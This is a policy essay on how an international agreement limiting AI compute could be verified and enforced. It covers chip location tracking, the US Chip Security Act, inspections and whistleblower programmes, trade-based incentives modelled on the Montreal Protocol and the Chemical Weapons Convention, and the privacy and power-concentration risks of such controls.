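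The secret key is a more serious weakness. Someone who extracted it could install it on a cheap computer in Johor, which would answer the server while the real chip ran in Shenzhen. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, the 2025 survey by Scher and Thiergart, calls this the main security issue. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose identifying each chip by distinctive features of its hardware instead of a key. Their prototype identified up to 100% of chips correctly, but only in small tests.

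### The Chip Security Act

The US Congress may soon require some form of tracking for advanced AI chips sent abroad. Legislators introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it in March 2026. Eastland reports that the bill would direct the Commerce Department to require a location-tracking or inventory-monitoring mechanism for these chips. It would also oblige chipmakers to share credible information about diversion, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. The bill is due to go into the same annual defence bill as the Match Act, but Congress has not yet voted on the package.

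The bill allows alternatives to signal-delay checks. The committee's text, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), gives Commerce up to a year to impose a mechanism and accepts "periodic on-site audits" as one. Rehman, a blogger with no legal training, objects that owners who know when the auditors are coming can move the evidence. The objection is fair, because the text would permit surprise visits but does not require them. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) adds that a company's own attestation might also be enough, which would leave Commerce relying on the company it is trying to check.

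The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, has since said Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could do the tracking. Nvidia did not respond to questions about his account.

Nvidia's actions suggest that Foster is right. On 30 November, the company announced that specialised AI cloud companies outside the United States must run its free Fleet Intelligence software (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). The software estimates a chip's position from communication delays with Nvidia's servers, according to an earlier TRT World report, *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*.

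So far, Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool covers just over 100,000 chips, less than 2% of the company's production this year. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that Nvidia also plans physical inspections after delivery but has announced no penalties. Nvidia has given no timetable either, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). The tool can cryptographically prove the identity of Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, but not of older chips such as the H100.

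These measures would serve American export controls better than they would serve a treaty. China would be very unlikely to accept Nvidia's word about where American chips are, and Nvidia's software can't locate Huawei's chips. An agreement would need a joint body to run the landmark servers and every chipmaker to supply equivalent software.

### Finding sites that nobody declared

Someone who holds unregistered chips and keeps them off the internet will escape all these checks. Finding such a person takes inspectors, informants or spies.

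The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, lets any member demand an inspection anywhere on another member's territory. The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the convention's Executive Council vote within 12 hours to stop it. Copying this rule would remove the American and Chinese vetoes in the draft by Scher and colleagues, though the two governments may refuse to sign without a veto.

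The chemical convention lets the host wait up to 108 hours after inspectors arrive before admitting them to the site, which is long enough to wipe every machine in a data centre. The draft's limit of 24 hours from the order is much better.

However, by the convention's 25th anniversary no member had requested a challenge inspection. Requesting one means publicly accusing another member, and if inspectors find nothing, the government that asked looks foolish and invites a request against itself. Drafters could avoid this by giving inspectors a yearly quota of random visits that no state has to request. Random visits would be unlikely to find a rare hidden site, so inspectors would still need the right to follow a specific lead.

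*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says that inspections could begin now, with inspectors counting chips and installing cameras. The nearest comparison for cost is the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which carries out routine inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention and spends roughly €80 million a year.

Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts, which is enough to run about 100 H100s. An inspectorate could visit every site above 10 megawatts within a few years, but not every site above 0.1 megawatts. Electricity records would not narrow the search much, because cryptocurrency mines and factories also draw constant power.

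Exotic hiding places for compute are probably a distraction. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that a state could train on 100,000 H100-equivalents under the sea, but that satellites would probably spot the construction. It is far easier to hide compute in an ordinary industrial building, where deliveries and staff attract little attention.

Those staff are often the best source of information. A whistleblower programme would give them a confidential channel to the joint body, state exactly what they may report, and offer them protection abroad. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that how well it worked would depend on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are.

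If n people know about a hidden site, and each has a chance r of reporting it in a given year, the chance of at least one report that year is 1 − (1 − r)^n. If r is 1%, a site with 200 informed staff has an 87% chance of being reported within a year, compared with 18% for a site with 20. The calculation assumes that people decide independently. A government that chose loyal staff and threatened their families could push r close to zero.

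National intelligence agencies can gather evidence without anyone's permission, but other states may not believe their reports. Published evidence is more persuasive, and a new technique can extract it from open-weight models. When training begins, software fills a model with random numbers, dividing the work among the chip's processing units. This leaves a pattern in the finished model that differs between Nvidia's Hopper chips, which have 132 units, and its Blackwell chips, which have 148 or 152. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained* reports that a group called UnemploymentLabs found Blackwell patterns in several Chinese models. The pattern doesn't show where the chips were or whether the developers rented them legally. But under an agreement, a published model whose pattern matched no declared cluster would be a good reason to investigate.

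### Which methods are ready

Ansari, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* all find that methods relying on people are ahead of those relying on new devices.

| Method | Position now | What it still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections and interviews | Usable | Access and trained staff |
| Whistleblower programmes | Usable | Protection across borders |
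| Cloud billing records | Usable if the provider is honest | Sharing between providers |
| Customer checks and chip registers | Near-term | Common rules, and chip identities that are hard to copy |
| Signal-delay location checks | Near-term in software | Keys that owners cannot extract |
| Recognising training from power and network data | Works with cooperative operators | Tests against operators who disguise their work |
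| Monitoring devices attached to chips | Research | Designs, manufacture and attempts to defeat them |
| Meters and off-switches inside chips | Research | A new generation of chips |

Scher and Thiergart disagree with Ansari about how long it will take to develop secure processors that sit beside AI chips and check their work. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test a version of one design in under two years and fit it to existing chips. Ansari puts the same family of devices in the research stage and quotes its designers' warning that strong physical security "could take several years". The timing matters because a device that fits existing chips would avoid the long wait for owners to replace their hardware.

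Scher and Thiergart also differ with Ansari on slowing the connections between groups of chips. Scher and Thiergart suggest groups of 128, with fast links inside each group and slow ones to the outside. A group could then answer users' questions but could not usefully contribute to a large training run. By itself, a group of 128 H100s would reach about 4 × 10^23 FLOP in 90 days, which is under the draft treaty's ceiling. Scher and Thiergart think this needs only minor changes to existing technology. Ansari considers external limits near-term but those built into chips speculative, and cites a warning that distributed training can now work with about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth. If bandwidth needs keep falling, the limits would help only temporarily.

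The surveys seem further apart on whether verification as a whole is feasible. Koopmanschap and Barten believe inspectors could prevent violations at known sites today, whereas Ansari concludes that the mechanisms a treaty needs most are the least mature. They are answering different questions, since Koopmanschap and Barten count on permanent inspectors who can shut a facility down as a last resort, while Ansari asks what could prove compliance without that much access. Harack and colleagues fall in between, estimating five years of serious effort for data centres. An agreement signed next year would therefore have to rely on intrusive inspections, which armies and AI companies will resist most.

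### How two treaties drew in outsiders

None of these methods helps with a state that never agreed to them. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, gave states a reason to join by restricting trade with non-members. From 1990 its members had to ban imports of the main chemicals from non-members. From 1993 they also had to ban exports of those chemicals to non-members and imports from them of products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators and air conditioners. A non-member could be exempted from these bans if the members agreed that it was following the rules anyway.

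An outsider thus lost both suppliers and customers, and lost more each time another country joined. This made staying out less and less attractive, the reverse of unravelling. The protocol came into force in 1989 with 29 states and the European Community, and by 2009 every member of the United Nations had joined.

Trade was only part of the reason. Poorer countries had ten extra years to comply, and in 1990 the members agreed to set up a fund to pay their costs. China then joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Chemical companies were also developing substitutes, and the discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985 had made the danger plain. South Korea, a large exporter of manufactured goods, joined in 1992, shortly before the ban on products, which suggests that trade mattered more there. But there is no way to test whether the fund or the trade bans had more effect overall.

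The Chemical Weapons Convention sorts chemicals into three lists. From the start, members could transfer chemicals on the first list, the most dangerous, only to one another. Since April 2000, they have also been barred from trading chemicals on the second list with non-members. A non-member can still receive chemicals on the third list, which have large industrial uses, if it certifies what it will do with them.

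The threat of lost trade helped persuade the United States itself to join the Chemical Weapons Convention. American chemical companies warned that staying out could cost them about $600 million a year in exports, and the Senate approved the convention in April 1997, five days before it came into force. The United States also had other reasons to join, since its diplomats had helped write the convention and it was already destroying its chemical weapons.

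The convention began with 87 members and had 193 by 2025. Egypt, Israel and North Korea were still outside, and Syria joined only in 2013, after a nerve gas attack near Damascus and an American threat of force. Trade restrictions were much more persuasive to countries that wanted to sell chemicals than to those that wanted to keep the option of using them as weapons. Similar restrictions in a compute agreement could win over a country that wants data centres for business, but probably not a government set on building superintelligence first.

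### Making chip supply depend on joining

Haydn Belfield, a researcher on AI governance, has proposed a Secure Chips Agreement, which Ansari describes as a Non-Proliferation Treaty for the most advanced AI chips. Only states that accept the rules could buy the chips. The draft by Scher and colleagues contains a similar bargain. If such a bargain worked, it would cover owners and developers in non-party states, the last row of the coverage table.

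Chips suit this approach better than refrigerants did, because only a few companies can make advanced AI chips, whereas many countries could make the ozone-destroying chemicals. But chips keep working for years after delivery. A state could join, fill its data centres and leave, and the members could then withhold only future deliveries.

Members would keep more influence if chips needed a renewable licence. Ansari cites a RAND design in which a chip drops to 1% of its normal performance when its licence expires. That would also make smuggled chips nearly useless, even if nobody found them. But the design needs research and new hardware, and few governments would want to build their economies on chips that foreigners could slow down.

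A rival supplier could undo the arrangement. Huawei makes only a small share of the world's AI chips, but many outsiders would need only a few. A state that wanted 20,000 H100-equivalents would take little more than 2% of Huawei's estimated output for 2026. China currently wants those chips for itself, but if it stayed outside the agreement, it could still spare enough to supply a few favoured governments. Strict conditions may also encourage the rival. Ansari describes a model by Yoon and colleagues in which excessively strict export controls speed up the growth of the other side's chip industry. The bargain is therefore much stronger if China joins.

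Poorer states might find membership expensive, or pointless if they have no AI chips to lose. The IAEA's "small quantities protocol" is a useful precedent. It suspends most routine inspections for roughly 100 countries with little or no nuclear material until they acquire more. A country with no large clusters could declare that it has none and accept an occasional visit. The members could pay for its register, as the Montreal fund paid for new refrigerator factories. The country would also need a share of the benefits, such as the supervised compute that the draft offers to outsiders, because otherwise it would be joining mainly to protect other countries' lead.

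Many governments would resent rules written only by the United States and China. India refused to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty because it let five countries keep nuclear weapons and denied them to everyone else. The Montreal Protocol handled this better, because after 1990 its members could tighten the rules only if majorities of both the developing and the industrialised countries agreed. The draft by Scher and colleagues lets either superpower block a decision of the Executive Council, which makes it closer to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

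Suppliers also have to apply the same conditions to friendly states as to everyone else. In 1992 a group of nuclear exporters agreed to sell reactors and fuel to states without recognised nuclear weapons only if those states opened all their nuclear work to inspection. Argentina joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1995 and Brazil in 1998, although both had already returned to civilian rule and settled their nuclear rivalry, which may also explain why they joined. In 2008 the exporters exempted India, which had tested nuclear weapons and still had not joined the treaty. Rich customers would put similar pressure on chip suppliers to grant exemptions.

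Buyers should have to accept verification to get chips, but they should not have to be formal members of the agreement. The Montreal Protocol makes a similar exception for outsiders that follow its rules. Taiwan, which might not be able to join, could then still qualify.

### Privacy and concentrated power

Every measure that brings in more actors also collects more information about them. Marketplace (2025) quotes a critic of location tracking who expects many buyers to be uncomfortable with that level of surveillance. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the Chip Security Act, replies that the tracking software would confirm only a chip's approximate region and could not access models or data. It adds that chip companies already collect more revealing information from their customers, such as power consumption.

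That is a good answer for location checks but doesn't apply to customer checks, which record who is renting compute and why. A start-up might not want its cloud provider, which may also be its competitor, to know its plans. Ansari adds that sending such records from Europe to the United States could conflict with European privacy law. Counting chip-hours without inspecting the work would limit the intrusion, as would exempting customers far below the threshold.

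Foreign governments worry about control as well as privacy. China's cybersecurity regulator has asked Nvidia whether location features could serve as backdoors, which the company denies. Transformer points out that signal-delay checks need neither a backdoor nor a remote off-switch, but a suspicious buyer still has to take this on trust if the software comes from an American company and reports to its servers. CSET recommends that a third party certified by the US Commerce Department run the servers, but US certification would not reassure Beijing. Under a treaty, engineers from both sides would have to examine the code.

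The greatest danger is that a few governments could decide who may use advanced computing. A corrupt government could use a chip register to find its opponents' machines, and established AI companies could lobby for rules that keep out smaller rivals. Remote off-switches would be worse, because whoever controlled them could threaten another country's hospitals and banks as well as its AI labs.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes two safeguards. One limits verification to large-scale computing, which conflicts with the low thresholds that a strict ceiling needs. The other requires several parties to approve any enforcement through the chips, which protects small countries only if they are among those parties. Drafters could also leave out remote off-switches. The members would lose their quickest response to a violation, but more states might accept a register and inspections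 if these did not let a foreign government turn off their computers.
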